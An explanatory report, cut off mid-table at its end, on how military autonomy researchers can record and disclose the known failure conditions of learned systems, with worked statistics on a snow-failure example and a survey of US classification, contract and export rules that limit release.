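# Disclosing safety limitations in military autonomy research

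## What there is to disclose, who knows it and who needs it

Military autonomy research develops and tests machines and software that carry out part of a military task, such as finding a route, recognising a vehicle, proposing a strike or firing a weapon, without a person controlling each step. Universities, government laboratories and companies do this work, often together and across borders, and defence ministries fund much of it. In testing, these teams find limitations, which are known conditions in which a system fails, behaves unsafely or remains untested. For example, heavy rain may blind a sensor, or a recognition system may not have been tested in snow. Disclosure means reporting a limitation to someone outside the team that found it, such as the ministry that funded the work, the soldiers who will use the system, an ally or the readers of a journal.

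### Weapons, vehicles and advisers

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Most writers start from the American definition, which the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since 2025) set out in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023): an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The classification depends on what the operator does, however simple or sophisticated the machine is. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous. It is "semi-autonomous" only if it engages targets that an operator has selected, and the selection has to be fairly specific. For example, a missile fired at a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but the same missile sent to look for any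 tank of a certain model is autonomous.

Autonomous navigation does not involve choosing targets, and the directive does not apply to an unarmed drone that plans its own path and flies without satellite positioning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes navigation aids and automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. It also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission alone, from goal to strike, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Specialists use "autonomous" loosely, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) complains.

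Other software advises commanders and leaves the decision to them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes a 2025 US Air Force exercise in which human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes. AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of those would not have worked.

There is disagreement over whether advisory software should be classed with weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs force without a human operator. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing extra oversight of learned systems that only advise on lethal force. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Defense Department to update its directive within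 90 days, but no revised text seems to be public as of early December.

The Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to verify, before forces field certain autonomous weapons, that operators have the training and doctrine to understand the system's limitations. The directive does not require this check for an unarmed vehicle or a planning tool that does not count as a weapon, so a team that finds a fault in one of those has to look elsewhere for someone responsible for asking about it.

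### How learned systems fail

A conventional guided weapon follows rules that engineers wrote and can read. When it malfunctions, they can usually trace the fault to a part or a line of code and predict when it will recur. A learned system gets its behaviour from labelled examples. A training program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs match the labels, and nobody specifies which features of an image the finished system relies on. Its developers find that out by testing, which covers only the conditions they thought to include.

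The most common problem arises when conditions differ from those in the training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, describes the standard example. An experimental US Air Force program performed well when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The angle, sensor and number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the public account which change caused the errors.

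*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examined networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which are made with radar from a moving aircraft. One network scored 96.8% on scenes like those in its training data but 22.8% on new scenes. When the researchers erased the background and left only the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. On an older dataset, they blanked out the vehicle and kept a thin frame of ground around it. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times chance, because it had learned the ground along with the vehicle. Testing it only on scenes like those in its training data would not have revealed this.

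Deliberate deception exploits similar weaknesses through inputs that somebody has chosen. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* (2021) describes how researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. A human driver would have thought the sign odd. Armies have always used decoys, but a decoy for a learned system need not fool a person, so a soldier looking at the same scene may not notice anything wrong.

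Interactions between systems can also cause failures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon patrolling a border that misclassifies warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side has a similar weapon, it could classify the return fire as an attack too. Each weapon might have passed every test its own developers ran, because neither team had the other's weapon to test against. The case is hypothetical, and the evidence for this kind of failure is weaker than for the other kinds.

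The last kind involves the operator. People who work with a machine that is usually right stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as having very few civilians. The soldiers who act on the rating have no reason to doubt it and no time to audit it. Speed makes this worse. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the reporter Katrina Manson, puts the capacity of Maven, the US military's main targeting software, at 5,000 targets a day, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Before large language models were added, it was about 1,000 a day. Many people share the work, but Manson thinks their ability to cross-check is eroding.

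More testing reduces the number of unknown failures but cannot eliminate them. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems will suffer some failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because battlefield data varies more than any sample used to build and test the systems. The definition of a limitation therefore has to include untested conditions as well as failed tests.

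### Who does the work, and when each finds out

University groups on defence grants tend to see failures first, on recorded data or in simulation, long before a weapon exists. They know their test conditions exactly and can often explain what caused a failure. But they usually know nothing about the product, and some do not know there is one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, at Harvard and the US Army War College, write that AI researchers are often unaware that their work may shape combat. Such a group may have a useful warning and not know who needs it.

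Government laboratories compare prototypes and test them on military data that universities cannot hold. Contractors see failures during integration, when the recogniser first runs on the real vehicle with the real sensor, and again after delivery through fault reports and maintenance logs. In practice these bodies share a test range. The NGA, the US agency for imagery and mapping intelligence, describes a four-day trial near Fort Bragg that it ran with an Army corps, a national laboratory and a technology company. They tested a prototype that detects and catalogues objects in video. If the prototype had failed there, all four organisations would have known at the same time, but each would have had its own rules about whom to tell.

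Official testers get involved later. In the United States, the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges weapons tests. Under the directive, this office approves operational test plans for major programmes and sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding. The units that use the system are the last to learn of its limitations, though they are sometimes the first to learn of a particular fault.

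Multinational programmes add partners at each of these points. NATO's Science and Technology Organization brings together researchers paid by their own governments. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run joint trials of AI and autonomous vehicles since 2023. The European Defence Fund, an EU programme, gives grants to consortia from at least three countries. Interaction failures are most likely to appear in joint trials, which may be the first time equipment from different countries has run together. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in its 2021 *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that testing and evaluation were an important but under-represented part of allied cooperation on military AI.

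### Three kinds of information

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. Simpson disclosed one when he described the Air Force program. He gave the rough accuracy, the misplaced confidence and the change of viewpoint, but the published account does not name the program, so readers can learn from the failure without being told which system it was.

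Test conditions are the settings in which a result was obtained, including weather, terrain, targets, jamming, operators, and whether the trial was simulated or live. Researchers publish these fairly freely for generic work. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports that its military test images show people and vehicles from the air and from the ground, some of them small or partly hidden. A similar list may be more sensitive for a fielded weapon, because anyone who knows every condition the system has passed can work out which conditions were never tried.

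Unsafe behaviour seen in use differs from both because it is an event with a date, a place and a unit. The gravest form is what the Defense Department calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Such an event is strong evidence that a problem is real, but it is hard to describe without revealing an operation. The people present know what the machine did but may have no way to find out why.

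None of this means that a system should be scrapped. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and it expressly rejects lowering risk by never engaging targets. Whoever decides what level is acceptable needs to know the system's limitations.

### Six audiences

The sponsor is the defence body that pays for the research and sets its terms. It has the widest choice of responses to a limitation, since it can fund a repair, order another trial, restrict the conditions of use or cancel the project. It may also have promised its superiors a success, which gives researchers a reason to put bad news in writing.

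Users need warnings more than theory. Popular Science observes that if testing shows a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. The testing helps them only if someone tells them the result. In the United States, the group of users is changing as the Pentagon sets up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the latest planning guidance on 2 December.

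A partner country is another state that takes part in the research, or is likely to use the system or fight alongside it. If it knows about a limitation, it can refuse a purchase, keep its own aircraft away from a weapon that might misidentify them, or run trials in terrain where the developer did not test. Otherwise it has to rely on tests that others ran, perhaps for a different climate.

Other researchers can reproduce a failure, look for its cause and check whether their own systems share it, as they often will. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found the same reliance on background in a small network trained from scratch as in a large pretrained one, so the warning applies well beyond the first model tested.

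Legislators and the public decide whether to pay for these systems and what law should govern them. To do that, they need to know whether the systems work, but not the exact angle at which a sensor fails. Jon Bateman, hosting a 2026 Carnegie Endowment podcast on AI in the Iran war, said the US government would not even tell people whether the systems work.

Rival states could use disclosed limitations to defeat a system or to avoid an accidental clash with it. An enemy that learns a failure mode can build a decoy that exploits it or wait for weather in which the system fails. It might also decide not to fire warning shots if it knows that a patrol system misreads them. *AI and International Security* (2023), a UNIDIR study by Puscas, warns that malfunctions can lead states to miscalculate and escalate, and lists information exchange among the measures that have historically reduced mistrust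 between them. Whether openness about weaknesses makes war or accidents more likely on balance is disputed.

No single international norm specifies which of these audiences a researcher should inform, or when. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards even for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia opposed. Government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028. States have postponed deciding whether it will be binding, and it is not yet clear whether it will include a duty to report failures.

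For now, several sets of rules that developed separately govern disclosure. Contracts determine who may publish and who reads the draft first, while secrecy law and export controls limit who may see the data. Military safety systems collect reports of accidents and near misses, and academic custom calls for researchers to publish their methods and negative results. One finding can fall under all of these rules. For example, a doctoral student whose grant permits publication may be using a contractor's dataset and a test vehicle on loan from a partner government when they discover that the vehicle does not stop for people lying down.

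## Recording a failure so that others can act on it

If the student with the borrowed vehicle reports only that it does not stop for people lying down, the sponsor's engineers will have to repeat the work. They will want to know how often it happened, which software release was running, whether the "person" was a dummy on dry tarmac or a colleague in long grass, and whether the vehicle failed to detect anyone or detected them and drove on. By the time they ask, the vehicle may be back with its owner and the student may have graduated. Writing the answers down at the time takes a page or two.

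### What a usable record contains

Two entries describe the behaviour: what the system did and what it should have done. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) recounts a 2023 accident in San Francisco that shows why a record needs both. A human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car detected her and braked hard but still struck her. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineer who knew only that the car had struck a pedestrian would probably have checked the detector, which had worked. Comparing what the car did with what it should have done reveals other faults. The car predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance but sped up. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but the software no longer accounted for her once she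 was under the car, and it drove off when it should have stayed still.

Test conditions should be recorded as numbers wherever the team can supply them. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists many factors that can matter, including sun angle, visibility, vegetation, snow and ice, wildlife, bystanders and radio traffic, and puts the possible combinations in the billions to trillions. "Clear weather" is therefore too vague. It is better to record the height of the sun, the visibility in kilometres and the state of the ground, because another team can reproduce these conditions or compare them with its own climate. The entry should also state whether the run was live or simulated.

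Readers need the number of trials to judge how often the system fails, since three failures in four runs call for a different response than three in 4,000. They also need to know whether the failure recurs when the team replays the same recorded data. If it recurs every time, engineers can work on it at a desk. If it recurs once in fifty replays, the cause may be timing or deliberate randomness in the software, and engineers will need detailed logs from the run that went wrong.

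Severity is the harm that the failure caused or could have caused. In the US military, it also affects who has to approve continued use. According to slides on Pentagon safety policy from the defence industry association NDIA, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk needs approval from the executive above them, and a high risk needs approval from the top acquisition official of the service or agency. The risk level combines severity with probability, so the failure rate that a team records can also change who has to approve the risk.

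A failure report should label a suspected cause as a suspicion until someone has tested it. Self-driving cars often brake for obstacles that are not there, and Cummings reports that nobody knows why. Some evidence suggests that shadows are responsible, and low sun may contribute. If a tester wrote only "shadows", the next engineer might not investigate further.

For a learned system, the software version has to identify the trained model as well as the program around it. The Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on another platform. Two vehicles with nominally the same recogniser may therefore behave differently.

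The last entry, what the team never tested, cannot be a complete list when there are trillions of combinations. It is more practical to give the ranges that the tests covered and then name the important gaps. For example, the team could write that the drone flew between 300 and 500 metres, in daylight, with no more than three vehicles in view, and never in falling snow. This is probably the most useful entry for a partner country with a different climate, but it is also the one that an enemy would most like to read.

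### A recogniser that fails over snow

Suppose a recogniser names vehicles in video from a drone. Testers fly the drone 1,200 times past vehicles whose identity they know, and the recogniser misses or misnames the vehicle in 24 runs. The failure rate is 2%, which may well satisfy the sponsor. The table splits the runs by what was on the ground. The 95% interval is a range of failure rates that fit the results reasonably well, and it is wider when there are fewer runs.

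| Ground | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 60 | 18 | 30% | about 20 to 43% |
| Everything else | 1,140 | 6 | 0.5% | about 0.2 to 1.1% |
| All runs | 1,200 | 24 | 2% | about 1.3 to 3.0% |

Snow accounts for 5% of the runs and 75% of the failures. The overall rate combines a 30% failure rate over snow with a 0.5% rate elsewhere, weighted by each condition's share of the test schedule, which has nothing to do with where anyone will use the drone. A unit that winters in the north and flies 60% of its missions over snow should expect failures in about 18% of them. The interval around the overall rate is also misleading because it looks precise, yet even its upper end, 3%, is a tenth of the measured rate over snow.

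Chance cannot explain the difference. If snow had no effect, about one of the 24 failures would have fallen in those 60 runs. But small groups can produce false alarms. With a true failure rate of 2%, a group of 20 runs has about a 6% chance of two or more failures. A team that divides its data into thirty such groups should expect one or two of them to have that many failures by chance, and should repeat those runs before announcing a limitation.

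The interval also assumes that the runs were independent. But the 60 runs over snow may have been six flights, each passing the same parked vehicles ten times. If the drone misses a lorry on the first pass, it will probably miss it on the second. With a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 between passes on the same flight, 60 runs carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 11 to 59%, which still shows a limitation but leaves its size much less certain.

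The figures also don't show that snow is the cause. Perhaps the team flew over snow only in January, when the sun was low, or used a different camera in the cold. The cause was similarly unclear in the Air Force's targeting test. To separate the causes, the team would need to fly the same vehicles over both snow and bare ground, with the same camera and sun angle.

Until then, a usable entry might read as follows. Release 3.2 missed 14 vehicles and misidentified four in 60 live runs over snow-covered ground, on six flights in January at 300 to 500 metres. It failed in six of 1,140 runs elsewhere. All four misidentified vehicles were farm lorries that it labelled as armoured vehicles, an error that could lead to an attack on civilians. It should have identified each vehicle correctly or reported that it could not. The failures recur when the team replays the video. The team suspects that the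 training data has too few snow scenes but has not checked. The team has not flight-tested the release in falling snow, over snow at night, or against vehicles painted white.

### When there are no failures to count

A test result with no failures also needs a margin of error. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula does not work in this case. It gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero, whether the team made ten runs or ten thousand.

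The rule of three gives a better answer: after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Cook (2010) derives it in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

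(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Three hundred clean runs therefore support the statement "below 1%" and nothing stronger. Saying "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000. People tend to infer more than this from a clean record. A system that fails on average once in 200 runs will still get through 300 without a failure more than one time in five. Surgeons face the same temptation with a new operation that has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, recommends the rule and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

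Suppose engineers retrain the recogniser on snow scenes and fly it over snow another 60 times without a failure. That is a great improvement on 18 failures, but it supports only the claim that the failure rate over snow is now below 5%. To show that the recogniser fails over snow no more often than the 0.5% measured elsewhere, they would need about 600 flights without a failure.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, explains. A change in weather, terrain or software can alter that probability. After such a change, 3/*n* is a bound only for the earlier conditions or release. Two hundred clean runs on the old release and 100 on the new one cannot be counted as 300 unless someone can show that the update made no difference.

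With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show this by reading the changed lines, but it is much harder with a learned model. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity and rapid changes of configuration among the reasons why results from particular tests do not generalise. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems offers a partial remedy, which is to isolate safety-critical code so that a change elsewhere needs less retesting. This helps when developers add a new map display, but not when they retrain a recogniser. The NDIA slides likewise describe an official risk acceptance as valid only for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment.

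A team that manages 20 live runs a day needs 150 flying days to complete 3,000, and developers may well release a new version before then. Live trials alone may therefore never establish a tight bound on the rate of rare failures for any version that troops use, which is a large part of the appeal of simulation.

### Failures between people and machines

Counting wrong labels works when the machine's output is plainly right or wrong, but less well when the output is acceptable and the operator misreads it, ignores it or trusts it too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), from the British firm Synoptix, proposes a method for classifying such failures. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier, at the design stage.

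The method has five steps. Analysts draw a diagram of everything the person and the machine do, showing each of them as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one passes something to the other. For each point, they go through a general list of possible failures, then restate the relevant ones for the particular system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

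Two sets of questions guide the third step. The first is about the person's intent, and whether they use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The second covers six properties of the machine's behaviour. The right-hand column applies them to the fictional recogniser.

| Property | Question | How a problem might look in the recogniser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | It fails on three vehicles in ten over snow |
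| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of them involve snow |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Replaying a video produces a different label |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | The label flips when the drone moves a metre |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | It reports high confidence through an icy lens |
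| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design conditions? | It copes with frost but collapses in lying snow |

The authors work through a hypothetical air traffic control tool that recommends a landing order. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their example, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. They trace this failure back to two possible causes: data at the edge of the tool's design conditions, and a recommended order that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. Tracing forward, they find that the controller might accept the recommendation without understanding it or give up on the tool altogether.

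These two reactions need different remedies, and a record that listed only "operator error" as the cause would not distinguish them. With the recogniser, one operator might keep accepting its labels over snow, while another who had seen several bad labels might ignore good ones over grass. The second reaction would never appear in the recogniser's accuracy figures. Larwood and colleagues have shown that the method can organise an analysis, but their example is fictional, so it is not evidence that analysts find more failures with the method than they would without it. They also give no fixed procedure for the tracing step.

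Similar failures can occur between machines. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with an imaginary case set in 2035. Under jamming, two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and no human can resolve the conflict.

CNAS recommends that the US armed services put someone in charge of making such systems work together, and that test authorities coordinate their policies so they can certify that the systems work together. It also wants programmes to share simulation tools, and the Defense Department to explore standards for behaviour, comparable to the procedures that human crews learn. Existing standards mostly deal with how machines exchange data, but two drones can exchange data perfectly and still identify the target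 differently. A limitation record therefore also needs to include which other systems were present, which versions they were running and what passed between them.

### Logs, reports, cards and safety cases

Defence projects already produce several kinds of document that could record a limitation. The longest-lived is the hazard log, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) defines as a continually updated record of a system's hazards, accidents and accident sequences. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires eight kinds of entry, according to NDIA (2014): hazards, associated mishaps, risk assessments, possible mitigations, the mitigations selected, the status of each hazard, verification that the risk has fallen, and formal acceptances of risk. Such a log is a good way to ensure that somebody deals with a known problem. But the eight do not include separate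 entries for the number of trials, the software version or the untested conditions, so a reader may find "poor recognition over snow: mitigated" with no way to judge that claim.

A hazard log also covers only the hazards someone has thought of. Cummings sorts self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Developers had anticipated two of them, missed detections and planning mistakes, which together made up 17% of crashes. The other two, false detections (50%) and mishandling of other people's unexpected actions (33%), emerged only after the cars were on real roads. A log based on what the designers expected would have had no heading for these last two groups, about five crashes in six.

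Test reports usually describe conditions and numbers much better, but each covers one trial of one version. The department notes in its guidebook on autonomous systems that traditional test plans also tend to start from the system's requirements. If the contract allows the recogniser to fail in 3% of runs and does not mention terrain, a recogniser that fails in 2% passes, wherever those failures occur. The snow result may be in an annex, or in a data file that nobody outside the test team opens.

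A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses and its measured performance in various conditions. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. The Defense Department's manual requires both in a programme's test strategy, but it does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, on the ground that test procedures for them are not mature. The cards can reveal a limitation before anyone flies. For example, an engineer who sees that hardly any training images contain snow can guess what will happen over snow. But a model card leaves out the camera, the aircraft and the operator, and it summarises performance without describing individual failures. System cards, which some AI companies publish, cover a complete product. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues,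 2023) includes model and system cards among the measures that might reduce mistrust between states.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. It should also identify and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For the recogniser, the broad claim might be that its labels are reliable enough to help an operator choose where to look. The 1,140 runs elsewhere support that claim, and the 18 failures over snow are a defeater. A rule against use over snow could answer it, but the safety case would then need evidence that operators notice patchy snow and obey the rule.

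A safety case is the only one of these formats that requires its writers to explain why the evidence is sufficient. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a claims-based framework of this kind for US defence AI. The department's guidebook warns that safety cases take a lot of time, become intricate, and make it hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The people who write them also generally want approval, and a defeater they overlook or choose not to mention leaves no visible gap, so an outside reader needs the underlying failure records to check the argument. Giving each limitation one permanent number across the log, the report, the card and the safety case would make this check much easier.

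### Getting the data out of the contractor

Government testers can fill in a record only if they can see what the developer has. Under the Defense Department's manual, they are supposed to work with the programme manager so that contracts provide access to training data, trained models, training methods and safety documents. A contractor has little reason to hand over a trained model after signing a contract that does not mention it. The hazard log should be easier to obtain. AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, a guide to the US safety standard, says that contractor and government should both have access to the log and that the government keeps rights to use its data. Having those rights does not necessarily allow officials to pass the data to an ally or a university.

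Under the manual, developers and testers also share an ordinary test set so that they can measure the model in the same way. Testers keep a second, independent set to themselves, which shares no examples with the first and includes some unfamiliar conditions. A limitation record should identify which set produced the result, because a good score is weaker evidence when the developers have seen the data for months than when they have never seen it.

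A group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts reached similar conclusions in a paper they completed in December 2024, after nearly two years of unofficial discussions. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the group's 22 recommendations. The experts recommend that test plans specify how testers will communicate results to everyone with a stake in them. They also recommend testing the complete system as well as its parts, under conditions as close as possible to real use. Before a force deploys a system in a new setting, they recommend identifying and dealing with the new hazards.

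Chinese and American experts agreed on this much, although they did not commit their governments to anything. The recommendations are very general and set no number of trials or acceptable failure rate, so a developer could claim to follow them with 30 runs or 3,000. Cummings argues that countries need to move past high-level guidelines to specific test protocols and physical ranges for carrying them out. She seems right about limitation records, since countries can compare failure rates only if they have measured them in roughly the same way.

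### How records go wrong

The snow example shows how an average can hide failures that a team has counted. In simulation, those failures may never occur at all. Ten thousand simulated runs over snow without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.03% by the rule of three, but only on the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator models snow only as white ground, and real snow also covers wheels and changes a vehicle's outline, that bound is almost no guide to the failure rate in real flights.

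Simulators can also go wrong in less obvious ways. According to the department's guidebook on autonomous systems, platforms such as Unity and Unreal Engine handle rotation differently, which makes them harder to connect to live systems. Software designed to make decisions in real time may also behave unrealistically when testers speed up the clock, although speed is one of the main reasons for using a simulator. The department recommends checking that simulated results match live ones in both average and spread. For the recogniser, a sensible first check would be to simulate the 60 snow runs and see whether roughly 18 fail. If none do, the team cannot yet use the simulator for snow.

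Cummings goes further and argues that no data-driven system can reach successful deployment through simulation alone. Her evidence comes from cars, which are driven among the public every day, and weapons cannot get comparable use in peacetime. That lack of use strengthens her case for test ranges, but a range will not reproduce a battlefield either. Some conditions will remain simulated or untested, and the record should identify them.

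Trials staged for success are harder to detect, because every number in the record may be accurate. The department warns that testing only in ideal conditions leads people to overestimate a system. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the manager of the recogniser programme postpones the snow flights because the weather is bad and a demonstration for the sponsor is due. The record then shows six failures in 1,140 runs, a rate of 0.5%, which is a quarter of what it would have been with the snow flights included. The best protection is to write down the planned runs before the trial and record the reason for each cancellation, so that a reader can see that all 60 missing flights were over snow.

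Near misses are the failures most easily left unrecorded. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its procurement teams to record and report significant near misses along with faults and accidents, and the US manual tells testers to document unexpected behaviour. But a near miss leaves no wreckage, and the person who prevented the accident may regard doing so as part of the job. Self-driving car companies have to report crashes to the US road safety regulator, but Cummings points out that they all rely on remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or take over the driving. Crash counts leave out the occasions when those staff stepped in successfully.

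The same thing can happen on a test range. If an operator corrects a label before the run ends, the testers may score the run as a success because the team as a whole got the right answer. That is a fair measure of the team, but the record should also show that the machine was wrong. If operators correct the machine in ten of 300 runs and the testers log all 300 as clean, a machine that failed about 3% of the time will be recorded as failing less than 1% of the time.

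## Checking what law and contract allow

The record of the snow failure would help a partner country's engineers, but the team that wrote it may not be allowed to send it. The team has to check whether the finding is classified, whether the contract requires approval before release, whether export control covers it, and which team members are foreign nationals. That order makes sense because a classified finding stays secret whatever the contract permits, and a contract can forbid releasing something that no export law covers. The nationality check also belongs at the start of the project, since a foreign student may have seen the data long before anyone thinks of publishing it.

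### Classification

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would harm national security, and only people with a clearance may see it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that matter to national security. Many limitations of a fielded weapon fit that description. The order forbids officials to classify something just to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. It also lets them classify a collection of individually harmless items that together reveal something sensitive. For example, each run over snow might be unclassified while the full record, with its altitudes, release number and list of untested conditions, is secret.

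Researchers do not decide whether a finding is classified. The sponsor's classification guide lists which facts about a programme are secret, and the team checks its finding against it. If the guide does not settle the matter and the team thinks the finding may need protection, the executive order on classification requires the team to protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

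University research has its own policy, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189. It responded to Soviet efforts to acquire American technology. A National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that the Soviet Union was obtaining a good deal of it, but that universities and open publication contributed little. The directive therefore leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work, and agencies must consider whether classification is needed before they award funding. Officials are not supposed to impose a lesser form of secrecy afterwards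 because they dislike a finding.

The directive's protection is weaker than it looks. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, welcomed the directive but found a loophole in its last sentence, which makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes. Export control rests on such statutes. A president can also replace the directive without Congress's approval. No president had done so by March 2026, when *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, described the directive as still current but the thinking behind it as under pressure.

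### Contract terms and markings

A contract may still restrict the release of a finding that is neither secret nor export-controlled. The Defense Department's standard disclosure clause bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract, or any related programme, unless the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. A contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release. The notice period was 45 days until the Defense Department (2013) changed the rule.

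Under the same 2013 rule, the parties should settle whether the work is fundamental research when they negotiate the proposal. A team that discovers an awkward failure in the second year is in a poor position to ask for that determination. The determination is also unavailable if the project involves "covered defense information". This category includes controlled technical information, which is unclassified technical information with a military or space use that the government restricts. Controlled technical information is one kind of controlled unclassified information (CUI), the general label for unclassified material that a law or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A university group that agreed to open publication could therefore endanger its fundamental research status by accepting a contractor's controlled footage of vehicles in snow for testing.

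The clause remains in place after this year's rewrite of procurement rules. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* directs contracting officers to use it whenever a contractor will have or generate unclassified information that may be unsuitable for the public. In July, a further revision (Defense Department, 2026) suspended the next phase of the department's cybersecurity certification scheme, due in November, but kept the basic requirement that contractors protect controlled information on their computers. Grants have their own terms, so a researcher has to read the award itself.

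Technical reports for the department also carry a distribution statement, a letter on the cover that indicates who else may have a copy. The Defense Department's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) defines six of these statements.

| Statement | Who may receive the report |
| --- | --- |
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
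| D | The Defense Department and its US contractors |
| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office approves |

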